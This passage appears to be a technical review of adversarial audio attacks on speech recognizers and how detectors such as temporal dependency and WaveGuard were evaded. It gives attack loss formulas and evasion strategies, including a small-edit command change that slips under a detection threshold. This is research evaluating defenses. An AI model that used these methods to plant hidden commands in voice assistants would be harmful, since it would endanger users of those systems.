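After breaking their own filters, Yang and colleagues turned to a detector that leaves the audio unchanged. A recognizer should transcribe the first half of a spoken sentence much the same way whether it receives only that half or the whole sentence. They called this consistency temporal dependency and expected adversarial examples to lack it, because the attacker optimizes the perturbation only for the complete recording.

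### Comparing the start of a recording with the whole

The recognizer transcribes the first fraction k of the recording, then the whole recording. The detector shortens the second transcript to the length of the first and measures how much the two differ, using the word error rate or the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The detector flags the recording as adversarial if the difference is large.

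In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "then good bye said the rats and they went home". From the first half of the recording, the recognizer produced "then good bye said the raps", which has one wrong letter out of 22. Yang and colleagues then altered the recording so that the full transcript read "hey google". The first half of the altered recording gave "he is", while the matching part of the full transcript is "hey g". Ignoring spaces, the detector compares "heis" with "heyg", and half the letters differ.

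Yang and colleagues tested the detector on examples of the 2018 attack, made from 50 Common Voice clips and 50 LibriSpeech clips with short, medium and long target phrases. They reported the area under the detection curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With the cut at the halfway point and word error rate as the detector's measure, the AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. A small neural network trained to distinguish the two kinds of recording reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The detector needs no training, but it needs a sentence long enough to cut, so they did not test it on one-word commands.

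DeepSpeech's design helps to explain these results. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, point out that it contains two recurrent networks, one running forward through the recording and one running backward. The letters it outputs for the first second therefore depend partly on later sound, and cutting off the end changes the backward network's internal states. The transcription of genuine speech mostly survives this change, but the ordinary attack tunes its perturbation to the states that the complete recording produces.

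### The first adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues knew that a fixed attack was not enough, so they tried three attacks that assume knowledge of the detector. They expected such attacks to be difficult because the detection process is not differentiable. The final comparison between the two transcripts is not differentiable, but an attacker doesn't need a gradient through it, because each transcript has its own differentiable CTC loss.

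The segment attack perturbs only the part of the recording before the cut. It succeeded on one of 50 samples in each dataset. In one failed attempt, the target was "this is an adversarial example", but the full transcript was "this is an adversarial losin ver", which ends with remnants of the speaker's "lost in reverie".

The concatenation attack perturbs the two parts of a recording separately and joins them. In one version the first part carries the beginning of the target and the second part the rest, and in the other the first part carries the whole target and the second part transcribes as silence. Both versions failed. In one example, the recognizer transcribed the separate parts as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but transcribed the joined recording as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift". Yang and colleagues took this as further evidence that temporal dependency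 matters, but it is weak evidence about the detector's security because neither version optimized the transcript of the complete recording, which the attacker needs to control.

The combination attack did optimize both transcripts:

minimize ‖d‖² + c · [loss(x + d, t) + loss((x + d)ₖ, tₖ)]

Here (x + d)ₖ is the part of the perturbed recording before the cut and tₖ is the corresponding part of the target phrase. In their overview of the adaptive tests, Yang and colleagues give only one outcome for this attack, an AUC of 0.873 on LibriSpeech and 0.877 on Common Voice. Those figures come from a test in which the attacker and the detector each chose the cut at random between 0.2 and 0.8 of the recording. Their detailed results show how much the AUC, here based on the word error rate, depended on which cuts each side used:

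| Cuts the attacker optimized for | AUC when the detector used one of those cuts | AUC when the detector cut at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.536–0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.633–0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.681–0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.715–0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | – | 0.873 |

An attacker who knew the cut reduced the detector to little better than guessing. With a known halfway cut, the AUC using the character error rate was 0.518. The defense therefore depended on hiding the cut. But the last column falls from 0.889 to 0.734 as the attacker covers more cuts, so randomness gave less protection. Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the randomized detector appeared robust in all cases.

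In the middle column, each extra cut made the attack less successful at the cuts it already covered. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation should be able to satisfy an additional condition by making the perturbation louder, so the falling success rate suggests that the optimization was stopping too early or getting stuck.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among their thirteen defenses because it was the only non-image defense they had seen at the main machine-learning conferences. They thought the combination attack looked almost exactly right, but they doubted the result because the attack did not always fool the detector even with no limit on distortion, which is a familiar warning sign.

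Tramèr and colleagues suspected two causes. The combination attack uses a single constant c to weight both losses, and they would have expected a separate weight for each. They also suspected the code of the 2018 attack, which is hard to debug and lowers the limit on the perturbation by 10% after every success. Extending it to a second transcript requires changing the test for success as well as the loss. Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could not find out which detail had gone wrong.

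They rebuilt the attack with one weight, intending to add a second only if it proved necessary. It didn't. Apart from the limit on the perturbation, the attack minimizes:

L(x′) = loss(x′, t) + loss(x′_pre, t_pre)

Here x′ is the perturbed recording, x′_pre is the part before the cut, and t is the target phrase. t_pre is the beginning of the target, cut to the length of the recognizer's current transcript of x′_pre. If the target is "this is an adversarial example" and that transcript has 12 characters, then t_pre is "this is an a". The attacker therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the phrase belongs before the cut.

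The detector compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. If the attack succeeds, the full transcript will equal t, so the attacker can aim the first part at the beginning of t from the start. The loss on the whole recording and the loss on the first part then push in compatible directions throughout the search. Aiming the first part at the current full transcript instead would make the two losses conflict, because early in the search the whole recording still transcribes as something close to the speaker's own sentence. The second loss would pull the first part toward that sentence while the first loss pulled the entire recording toward t.

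They attacked the harder, randomized version of the detector. They optimized for cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the recording simultaneously, hoping that an example that passed at all three would also pass at cuts in between, and found that it did. The attack lowered the limit on the perturbation only when the full transcript matched the target and the transcripts of the shortened recordings matched the beginning of the target exactly.

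Every attack produced its target phrase and fooled the detector. The detector doesn't require transcripts to agree exactly, since those of genuine speech often differ by a letter or so, as "raps" and "rats" did. At the cuts the attack covered, its examples look more consistent than many genuine recordings, so a stricter threshold would not help.

Since an unlimited attack should always succeed, Tramèr and colleagues compared the noise required instead. The median largest change to any sample was 41 without the detector and 46 with it, on 16-bit audio, where samples span 65,536 values. In decibels the difference is:

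20 · log₁₀(46/41) ≈ 1.0 dB

Yang and colleagues' attack on quantization had needed about 25 dB more distortion than the attack on an undefended recognizer. Evading the detector they considered stronger took far less extra distortion than defeating quantization, which they had dismissed. Tramèr and colleagues don't say how many recordings they used, and the median doesn't show how much distortion the hardest ones needed, but they released their code for others to check.

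Yang and colleagues had done much of what later guidelines ask for. They assumed that the attacker knew the defense, and they tried several strategies and wrote down nearly the right loss. Their test missed the weakness because of implementation details, which a reader of the equations would have had little reason to suspect. The results did show signs of a problem, because an unlimited attack sometimes failed and an attack became weaker when it had more to optimize.

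### Other attacks from 2019 to 2021

The detector also had a weakness that attackers could exploit without adapting to it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an untargeted attack that discards some of a recording's frequency components. In a test on Google's speech service, the experimenters assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector and cut each recording in half. The AUC was 0.527 on 266 adversarial and 534 genuine recordings. The experimenters had already dropped the 20% of adversarial recordings that gave no transcript. Keeping them would have made the detector look even worse, because two empty transcripts agree perfectly.

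This result makes sense given how the detector works. A targeted attack has to make the whole recording transcribe as the attacker's sentence, and it tends to fail when the end of the recording is missing. An attack that only damages the sound may corrupt the transcript of the first half in the same way whether or not the second half follows, so the two transcripts would be wrong but consistent.

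Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, limit the change to each sample to a fixed share of that sample's value, 20% in most experiments, so pauses stay quiet and the altered waveform follows the original. The attack's loss contains no term for the detector. At the five cuts they tested, the detector's AUC based on word error rate ranged from 0.524 to 0.770, while they list 0.930 to 0.955 for the 2018 attack.

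That comparison appears to involve two different recognizers. The figures for the 2018 attack match those that Yang and colleagues published for DeepSpeech, but Zhang and colleagues attacked Wav2letter+, a convolutional recognizer with no recurrent network running backward from the end of the recording. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of recognizer. Zhang and colleagues also report that prefix transcripts disagreed less for their examples than for the 2018 attack, which suggests that the limit itself helped. However, they use "temporal dependency" to mean the correlation between the altered and original waveforms, while the detector measures agreement between transcripts.

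Liu and Ditzler worked directly on DeepSpeech's internal states. They reasoned that an example would survive cutting if each letter depended on the sound at that moment and less on the states carried over from other moments. To the usual objective they added a term that penalizes the contribution of the backward network's states and rewards the contribution of the current input:

Φ₂ = Σ (‖U·hₜ‖² − ‖W·Xₜ‖²)

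Here hₜ is the state at time t, Xₜ is the input, U and W are the network's weights for the state and the input, and the sum runs over all times and all four of the network's internal gates. On the 100 Common Voice clips from the 2018 attack, cut in half, the AUC was 0.66 with the word error rate and 0.62 with the character error rate. The comparison figures, taken from Yang and colleagues, were 0.936 and 0.916. For the example with the longest target, the recognizer produced "helo google please cancel m" from half of the altered recording and "strage inlee" from the same portion of an ordinary adversarial example.

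It is hard to judge how much evading the detector degraded the attack. At the setting that produced these AUCs, the word error rate between the full transcript and the target was 21%, compared with 13% for the ordinary attack, so many examples missed the exact phrase. Liu and Ditzler put the average relative loudness at −30 dB, which is 15 dB louder than their figure of −45 dB for the ordinary attack. But −45 dB is at the quiet end of the range that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018. Their mean was −31 dB, and measured from that, the increase would be only about 1 dB.

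Their printed objective also can't be quite what they ran. With Φ₁ standing for the usual loss and noise terms, it reads:

α · Φ₁/(Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α) · Φ₂/(Φ₁ + Φ₂)

When α is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every recording, so it would give the optimizer no gradient to follow. Yet Liu and Ditzler report that attacks at that setting came close to their targets. Their code probably treated the denominators as constants when computing gradients. If so, the attack used a weighted sum of the two terms and the result stands, but anyone who implemented the formula as written would get an attack that doesn't work.

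A further test raised doubts about the original detection score. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, ran the temporal-dependency detector against fixed attacks while testing their own detector. On DeepSpeech, with the same 2018 attack, the temporal-dependency detector's AUC was 0.697, compared with the original 0.936. At the threshold they chose, it caught 61% of adversarial recordings and wrongly flagged 20% of genuine ones. They attribute the gap to their larger test, which used 1,000 adversarial recordings and ten target phrases, compared with 50 recordings and three phrases in Yang and colleagues' test.

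The detector's score also varied widely with the recognizer and the attack. On Lingvo, another recognizer, it scored 0.988 against the 2018 attack but 0.578 against an attack that hides its noise beneath louder sounds and simulates room acoustics to make the example more robust. Training an example to survive simulated rooms apparently also helped it survive cutting, although the attacker had not aimed for that.

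### The detector as a baseline

Even after these tests, *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) repeated the original claim that the detector can withstand adaptive attacks in its review of defenses against audio attacks. By 2024, even an attack that was not designed to evade the detector could do so. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), examples made on four substitute recognizers succeeded for all ten target commands on four online speech services with the detector in place, at cuts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

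Researchers have mostly used the temporal-dependency detector as a baseline for newer ones. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) compared it with their own detector, which looks for unusual uncertainty in the recognizer's output probabilities. Across seven recognizers and four languages, the temporal-dependency detector's average AUC was 0.95 against the 2018 attack, much closer to Yang and colleagues' figure than to Tao and colleagues' DeepSpeech result. Against three untargeted attacks, it averaged 0.74, 0.55 and 0.78. When its threshold was set to catch at least half of the untargeted examples, it also flagged 52% of genuine recordings.

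Tramèr and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of their test because on speech these usually just cause misspellings. But in experiments by Pizarro and colleagues, untargeted PGD produced word error rates of 90% or more on all seven recognizers, measured against each recognizer's own transcripts of the clean speech, so a user would have lost almost the whole sentence.

Pizarro and colleagues attacked their own detector adaptively, which reduced its accuracy to roughly chance before they added a filtering step. They tested the older detector only with fixed attacks, although they mention that Zhang and colleagues had evaded it. Its 0.95 therefore measures how well it catches attackers who don't know about it.

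No published work appears to have shown that the detector withstands an adaptive test as strong as the one from 2020. One variant remains largely unexplored. Yang and colleagues found that perturbing two halves separately and joining them destroyed the attacker's target sentence, while cutting and joining genuine speech did little harm, and they suggested using this difference for detection. Tramèr and colleagues pose a similar check as an exercise, in which the defender transcribes both halves separately and tests whether the joined transcripts match the transcript of the whole. An attacker could add a third loss that pushes the second half toward the rest of the target phrase. It is unclear whether this would make the perturbation another decibel louder or much more, since the second half would have to produce the right words without the sound that precedes it.

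## WaveGuard and detection by comparing transcripts

The temporal-dependency detector cuts a recording short and looks for a change in its transcript. WaveGuard, which Hussain and colleagues published in 2021, instead compares the transcript of the whole recording with that of a processed copy, and flags the recording if the two differ too much. Some of the processing is the same filtering and resampling that had already failed to repair adversarial recordings, but detection is easier than repair because even a garbled second transcript reveals the attack.

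If C is the recognizer and g the processing, WaveGuard raises an alarm when

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold

CER is the character error rate, measured here relative to the length of the longer transcript. The thresholds for DeepSpeech ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the processing, so about a third or more of the characters had to differ for the detector to flag the audio. In one example, the speaker says "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and an attack made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". DeepSpeech transcribed a processed copy as the speaker's sentence with one letter missing. The detector is designed to catch such large differences between the two transcripts.

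The recognizer has to run twice, but the runs can happen in parallel. The slowest kind of processing took 0.78 seconds per clip on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech.

### Five transformations

Three of the five transformations resemble those in earlier defenses. Quantization keeps 6 bits per sample, which leaves 64 possible values. Resampling lowers the rate to 6,000 samples per second, then raises it again by interpolation. Filtering weakens very low and very high frequencies without removing them, with cutoffs that depend on where each recording's energy is centered.

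The other two transformations reduce the speech to a compact description and build a new recording from it. Mel-spectrogram inversion cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures the strength and phase (position in the wave's cycle) of each frequency in each frame. It discards the phases, merges the frequencies into 80 bands, and puts the levels on a logarithmic scale, because people perceive loudness roughly that way. The bands are spaced more finely at low pitches, where people hear differences better. To rebuild the recording, it spreads each band's energy back over its frequencies and estimates phases that fit the resulting strengths. The new recording sounds like the same speech but has a different waveform.

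Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a sound source passing through a filter, as air from the vocal cords passes through the throat and mouth. Each sample is a weighted sum of the samples just before it, plus a remainder:

x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + a₂₀·x(n−20) + e(n)

For each 25-millisecond window (400 samples), WaveGuard chooses the 20 weights that minimize the average of e(n)². The weights capture the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, and e(n) represents the source. WaveGuard then replaces e(n) with random noise and runs the formula forward to produce new sound, in which the words are still intelligible, much as they are in a whisper.

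Hussain and colleagues expected these two methods to be the hardest to evade. A perturbation has to change the band levels or the weights to survive, and they argue that a large enough change would also change the phonetic content that people hear.

### Results against fixed attacks

On 100 Common Voice clips attacked with the 2018 method of Carlini and Wagner, all five versions of the detector had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. They did equally well against an attack on Google's Lingvo recognizer that hides its noise beneath louder sounds. Against a variant that simulates room acoustics, the AUC was 0.93 for quantization and 1.00 for the rest, although only 47% of those examples had worked. Scores were lowest, at 0.91 to 0.97, against a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that garbles the transcript of almost any recording. A garbled transcript is closer to the speaker's words than a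 planted command is, so the transcripts with and without the detector's transformation differ less.

The researchers had chosen the compression levels by how well they exposed the 2018 attack, and had set the thresholds using 50 further clips attacked with the same methods. These scores therefore come from a detector tuned to the attacks it was tested on. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not show that a detector is secure against an attacker who knows about it.

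### The adaptive attack

To evade WaveGuard, both the recording and its processed copy must transcribe as the attacker's target t:

minimize c·‖d‖² + c₁·loss(x + d, t) + c₂·loss(g(x + d), t)

No sample may change by more than a set bound. Hussain and colleagues set c₁ and c₂ to 1 because the two losses were similar in size, and they dropped the first term, as the released code of the 2018 attack does by default. The attack ran for 5,000 steps and lowered the bound by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly.

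The gradient of the second loss has to pass back through g. Straight-through BPDA, which treats g as if it changed nothing, was enough for quantization and filtering. For resampling it produced loud perturbations, so the researchers wrote a differentiable version of the resampling step. For mel inversion and LPC it did not work at all. Even when they raised the bound for LPC to 16,000, where the perturbation was louder than the speech, the detector caught every example. An attacker with that much freedom should be able to drown out the speaker, so the gradients were probably at fault. The likely cause is that the rebuilt waveform doesn't line up with the original, which is the same problem BPDA had with constant-bit-rate codecs.

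They therefore rewrote both methods as differentiable programs. For LPC they used the same random seed as the defense, so the attacker also knew the noise. For mel inversion they used the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which guesses the phases and improves the guess by repeatedly converting between waveform and spectrogram. They used the rewritten versions only to compute gradients.

The table gives results for the same 100 clips, with DeepSpeech as the recognizer and the thresholds unchanged. Bounds and changes are in 16-bit sample values. Accuracy is the share of adversarial and genuine recordings that the detector classified correctly.

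| Transformation | Bound | Mean largest change | Relative loudness | Exact target: recording / processed copy | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% / – | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% / 72% | 0.45 | 50.0% |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% / 81% | 0.11 | 50.0% |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% / 78% | 0.31 | 50.0% |
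| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% / 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% / 0% | 0.94 | 86.0% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% / 0% | 0.92 | 84.0% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% / 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% / 31% | 0.48 | 50.0% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% / 73% | 0.21 | 50.0% |

The three simple transformations failed at small distortions. With quantization, the AUC of 0.11 means the adversarial recordings usually had more consistent transcripts than genuine speech. Mel inversion and LPC failed only at mean distortions of 2,461 and 2,167, about 30 and 27 times the 81 that was enough without a defense. Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can bypass these two only with noise that people would hear.

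The WaveGuard paper avoids several mistakes made in earlier evaluations. It does not treat the failure of straight-through gradients as proof of robustness, and it gives the attacker full knowledge of the system. It also raises the distortion bound until every defense breaks and reports the distortion at which this happened. The attack grew stronger with each larger bound, as expected of a working attack.

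### Was the attack strong enough?

An attacker benefits well before a detector's AUC falls to 0.5, the point at which Hussain and colleagues count a defense as broken. Against the fixed 2018 attack, the mel and LPC detectors classified every recording correctly, so neither flagged any of the 100 genuine clips. The thresholds stayed the same in the adaptive test, so every error there was an adversarial recording that escaped. At a bound of 500, 9 of 100 escaped the mel detector and 28 escaped the LPC detector. At 1,000, 32 and 55 escaped. In the LPC test at 1,000, 72 of the recordings were transcribed exactly as the target, so at least 27 carried the attacker's exact command without raising an alarm. At that bound, the noise peaked at about 7% of the speech's peak, well below the published breaking point.

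The attack probably also missed examples that would have evaded the detector. It saved a perturbation only when both transcripts matched the target letter for letter, but the detector tolerates differences in about a third of the letters. At bounds of 500 and 1,000, no processed copy matched exactly, so the attack returned the perturbation from the last step, even if an earlier one had evaded the detector. Pintor and colleagues had found a similar bug in attacks on image classifiers.

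Every perturbation at those two bounds was as large as the bound allowed, which could mean that the optimizer was stuck or that the bound was too tight for a working attack. The transcripts of the unprocessed recordings are better evidence. Without a defense, the attack reached its target on every clip with a mean distortion of 81. With the second loss added and about six times as much distortion, only 34% of recordings matched the target in the mel test and 43% in the LPC test. The two losses evidently interfered with each other, and the attack kept their weights equal throughout instead of increasing the weight of whichever transcript was further from the target. Equal weights had been enough against the temporal-dependency detector, so they aren't necessarily the problem here, but Hussain and colleagues report no runs with other weights or more steps. Such tuning had made a large difference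 in the speaker-recognition tests of Chen and colleagues.

The breaking points are also rough measurements. At a bound of 4,000, at least 69 of the 100 mel runs ended without an exact match, so 2,461 is mostly an average over failed searches, not the smallest perturbation that works. The average is also lower than the printed algorithm suggests, because 69 runs ending at the bound would alone have brought it to 2,760. Some runs must have stopped short of the bound, or met the goal during the search and then failed the final test.

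The quantization results show how much a weaker attack can overstate the noise an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues' attack, which changed samples only by whole rounding steps, needed noise at −9.5 dB on Common Voice. WaveGuard's 6-bit version rounds more coarsely, with a step of 1,024 instead of 256 if the levels are evenly spaced. Yet the straight-through attack needed only −36.7 dB, about 27 dB less. This attack can push a sample near a rounding boundary just across it, so a change of 200 in the recording becomes a change of 1,024 in the processed copy. However, only 81% of its processed copies matched the target, compared with 100% for Yang and colleagues. A better attack on mel inversion or LPC might bring a similar reduction in noise.

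The explanation that perceptual representations filter out quiet perturbations is also doubtful. DeepSpeech's preprocessing is mel-based, and the ordinary attack still succeeds against it with very quiet noise. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that some recognizers use mel features, and they attribute the effect of mel inversion to reconstruction errors. Those errors make an attack harder, but they don't force the attacker to change what people hear.

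Much therefore depends on how good the substitute gradients were. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested a similar problem with neural audio codecs placed in front of a speech recognizer. These codecs convert sound into vectors and replace each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then do the same with the remainder several times. Choosing the nearest entry gives no useful gradient, so the attack used straight-through gradients instead. With a perturbation budget of 0.005, where full amplitude is 1, the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper stayed at about 7% behind the neural codecs, compared with 22% behind Opus and 59% behind MP3. The neural codecs' low error rate suggested even more robustness than a fixed attack had.

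Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice, for the gradient only, with a weighted average of all the entries:

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖²/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−‖r − eᵢ‖²/τ)

Here r is the vector to encode, the e's are the codebook entries, and τ controls how strongly the nearest entries dominate. They lowered τ during the attack so that the average gradually approached the hard choice. The new attack reduced its loss much further and substantially raised the error rate for codecs with few or moderately many codebooks. For mel inversion and LPC, Hussain and colleagues had already used more sophisticated substitutes than straight-through gradients, but they do not show how far the loss fell with them. They also do not say which of two phase-estimation algorithms the mel defense used, so the gradients may have come from a different algorithm than the one under attack.

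The adaptive test used only DeepSpeech, although the fixed attacks also covered Lingvo. It also capped the perturbation at the same level throughout the audio instead of placing noise where people are least likely to notice it. *Beyond Lₚ clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shaped perturbations to a model of human hearing, and 80 of 100 listeners found all of its samples less noisy than those of the 2018 attack. Hussain and colleagues published audio examples but report no listening test, so it is still unknown how noticeable an attack at a bound of 1,000 or 2,000 has to be.

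### What the CAPTCHA study broke

*Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2023) reports breaking WaveGuard with a 99% success rate. The researchers wanted to protect websites from bots that solve audio CAPTCHAs, which ask a visitor to type a few spoken words, letters or digits. The bots send the sound to a commercial speech recognizer, so the researchers looked for recordings that people can understand but recognizers transcribe as nothing.

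The Yeehaw Junction method builds on the earlier attack that discards weak frequency components. It removes components below one threshold and reduces the strongest ones to a second threshold, which flattens the peaks that recognizers rely on without changing their pitches. It then adds random noise, because a bot could undo the earlier attack by adding noise. It uses a binary search to find the mildest flattening that still produces an empty transcript.

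To test WaveGuard, Abdullah and colleagues put each transformation in front of a recognizer and ran Yeehaw Junction on 1,000 recordings of single words, digits and letters, stopping when the transcript was empty. The share of recordings that still produced some text was 0.1% with LPC, 0.2% with resampling, 0.4% with the mel-based method, 1% with filtering and 17.1% with quantization. The 99% figure is correct for four transformations, but the attack's success rate against quantization was about 83%. The study also claims a success rate above 99.99%, which is the estimated chance that a bot fails a six-character CAPTCHA. For quantization, the bot's chance of passing is 0.171 to the sixth power, or about 0.000025. The results table gives a figure 100,000 times smaller, apparently by mistake.

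None of this measures detection, because the CAPTCHA study doesn't compare the transcript of a recording with that of its processed copy, and it reports no AUC. Abdullah and colleagues describe WaveGuard as a way to undo perturbations so that the recognizer outputs the original words. Hussain and colleagues examined recovery as a side question, and it worked well for some attacks, but they state that their framework aims to detect adversarial recordings. If both transcripts were empty, the detector would find no difference and probably not flag the recording. If only the processed copy's transcript were empty, the character error rate would be 1 and the detector would flag the recording. The first case seems more likely, since the same kind of distortion often made recognizers it was not designed for output nothing, but the study does not report the transcripts needed to check this.

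The study also concerns a different attacker. The claim for WaveGuard against adaptive attacks is that nobody can hide a chosen command in a recording without adding clearly audible noise. Yeehaw Junction audibly distorts the recording and produces an empty transcript, which gives a voice assistant no command. In a listening study, 201 people transcribed its phrases of three or four words with an average of 1.21 word errors, or roughly a third of the words, compared with 1.50 errors for Google's reCAPTCHA. The phrases in the listening study came from other experiments, and the researchers checked the recordings made against WaveGuard only by listening to them. They also built a separate detector, with 89% precision and recall, so that recognition services could spot the CAPTCHAs.

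The result is therefore not evidence against WaveGuard's claim about quiet targeted commands, but it does show that WaveGuard's transformations cannot repair speech after this kind of heavy distortion. Abdullah and colleagues caution that WaveGuard was designed for attacks that optimize a perturbation, and that an attack that defeats it will not necessarily defeat every defense.

### Untargeted attacks and small changes

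Hussain and colleagues also present WaveGuard as a detector of untargeted attacks, but there is more direct evidence against this use. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, relied on the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Their attack changes only the hidden components, either raising them to the threshold of audibility or deleting them. It can run without any access to the recognizer, and it was not adapted to WaveGuard. The altered recordings had average word error rates of 36% to 50% on DeepSpeech, Google's service and the older recognizer Sphinx. WaveGuard's AUC against them was between 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing.

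Wu and Rajan also ran the 2018 attack, using as targets the wrong transcripts that their own attack had produced. WaveGuard's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 or 1.00 in the original test. They think the noise of the 2018 attack makes it easier to detect than theirs, but that does not explain why it was so much harder to detect than in the original test. The difference may come from the targets, which in the original test had little to do with what the speaker had said. When a target shares many words with the speaker's sentence, the transcripts from before and after processing differ less, even if the processing restores the sentence perfectly.

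An attacker could use this weakness without defeating any transformation. For example, if a speaker says "transfer nine dollars", an attack could make the system transcribe it as "transfer nine thousand dollars". The two sentences differ by 9 characters, and the longer one has 30, so the character error rate is 0.30. WaveGuard's threshold for mel inversion on DeepSpeech is 0.33, so the detector would not flag the recording even if mel inversion removed the perturbation completely. A lower threshold would catch this case but would also flag more genuine speech.

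Other researchers have mostly used WaveGuard to clean recordings. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) counts a defense as successful if the cleaned audio gives a different transcript or speaker identity, so destroying the speech counts as success. Resampling and mel reconstruction did best, but they considerably reduced sound quality. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the attack changes speech features inside a neural network and then synthesizes a new recording from them. With WaveGuard in front of Whisper, the word error rate was 57% under this attack, compared with 7% on clean speech and 75% without WaveGuard. The new attack was hardly better here than an older one that adds noise directly to the waveform, which reached 55% with WaveGuard in place. Neither attack had access to the defense. People transcribed the new attack's recordings with a word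 error rate of only 5.5%, far better than the listeners in the CAPTCHA study, so WaveGuard's transformations repair speech poorly even when the distortion hardly affects people.

### The two surviving transformations

*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) repeats the claim that mel inversion and LPC are strong options against adversarial audio. Nobody seems to have published a stronger white-box targeted attack on either method since 2021, so the claim still depends on the original test. The WaveGuard paper also tested adversarial examples transferred from the undefended recognizer, and the detector caught nearly all of them. But the researchers had only scaled up finished perturbations. Optimizing for examples that the recognizer transcribes with high confidence, as Chen and colleagues did for speaker recognition, would have been a harder test.

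MVP-EARS, a similar detector, compares the transcripts of several recognizers instead of processing the audio. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* attributes its attack's success against MVP-EARS to making the examples on several different recognizers, so that they fool many recognizers in the same way. This suggests that an attacker could also optimize a recording against several rebuilding methods at once.

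*VSMask* (2023) describes a tool that protects people from voice cloning by adding a perturbation, optimized in the mel spectrogram, to their recordings. WaveGuard's mel and LPC processing did not remove the protection. This doesn't show that WaveGuard's detector would fail, because spoiling a cloned voice is easier than forcing an exact transcript. But optimizing in the mel spectrogram could help an attacker avoid some of the trouble with gradients. The attacker could first find mel band levels that transcribe as the target phrase once the audio is rebuilt from them, and then search for a waveform that has those levels and also transcribes as the target without processing.

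## Dompteur and the measurement of audibility

Hussain and colleagues credited WaveGuard's two strongest transformations with forcing attackers to add audible noise. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) argue that this should be the whole aim of a defense. Nobody can rule out adversarial examples, they argue, because an attacker with full control over the input can always replace the recording with a spoken command. Their system is meant to make any successful attack audible. Testing whether it does requires a measure of audibility, and researchers have not agreed on one.

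### Auditory masking

People cannot hear everything a microphone records. In a quiet room, very low and very high sounds need far more energy than mid-range ones to be heard. A loud sound also raises the hearing threshold for other sounds, an effect called auditory masking. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies. It also hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterward, while the ear recovers, and to a lesser extent sounds that come just before it.

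Codecs such as MP3 use models of masking, and attackers use the same models to choose where to put noise. A recognizer that works at 16,000 samples per second receives frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, although the human voice lies roughly between 300 and 5,000 Hz. It therefore receives a lot of sound that a listener ignores or cannot hear.

### Removing what people cannot hear

Dompteur splits a recording into short frames and each frame into frequencies. S(n, k) is the level of frequency k in frame n, and H(n, k) is the hearing threshold there according to the masking model of the MPEG-1 audio standard. The filter deletes the components that are too quiet:

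T(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ; otherwise T(n, k) = S(n, k)

The margin Φ is measured in decibels. At Φ = 0 the filter deletes only components below the modeled hearing threshold, and at Φ = 12 it also deletes components up to 12 dB above it. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then train the recognizer from scratch on filtered speech, whereas most earlier filters were placed in front of an already trained model.

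Dompteur is built on Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. A Kaldi recognizer uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each frame contains, and a statistical model of word sequences to find the most likely sentence. The unmodified recognizer, trained on 81 hours of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, had a word error rate of 5.90%. The rate rose to 8.74% when the test speech was filtered with the masking filter at Φ = 0, which suggests that the recognizer had been using sounds people cannot hear. Dompteur's rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it had learned to recognize speech without those sounds.

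### The adaptive attack

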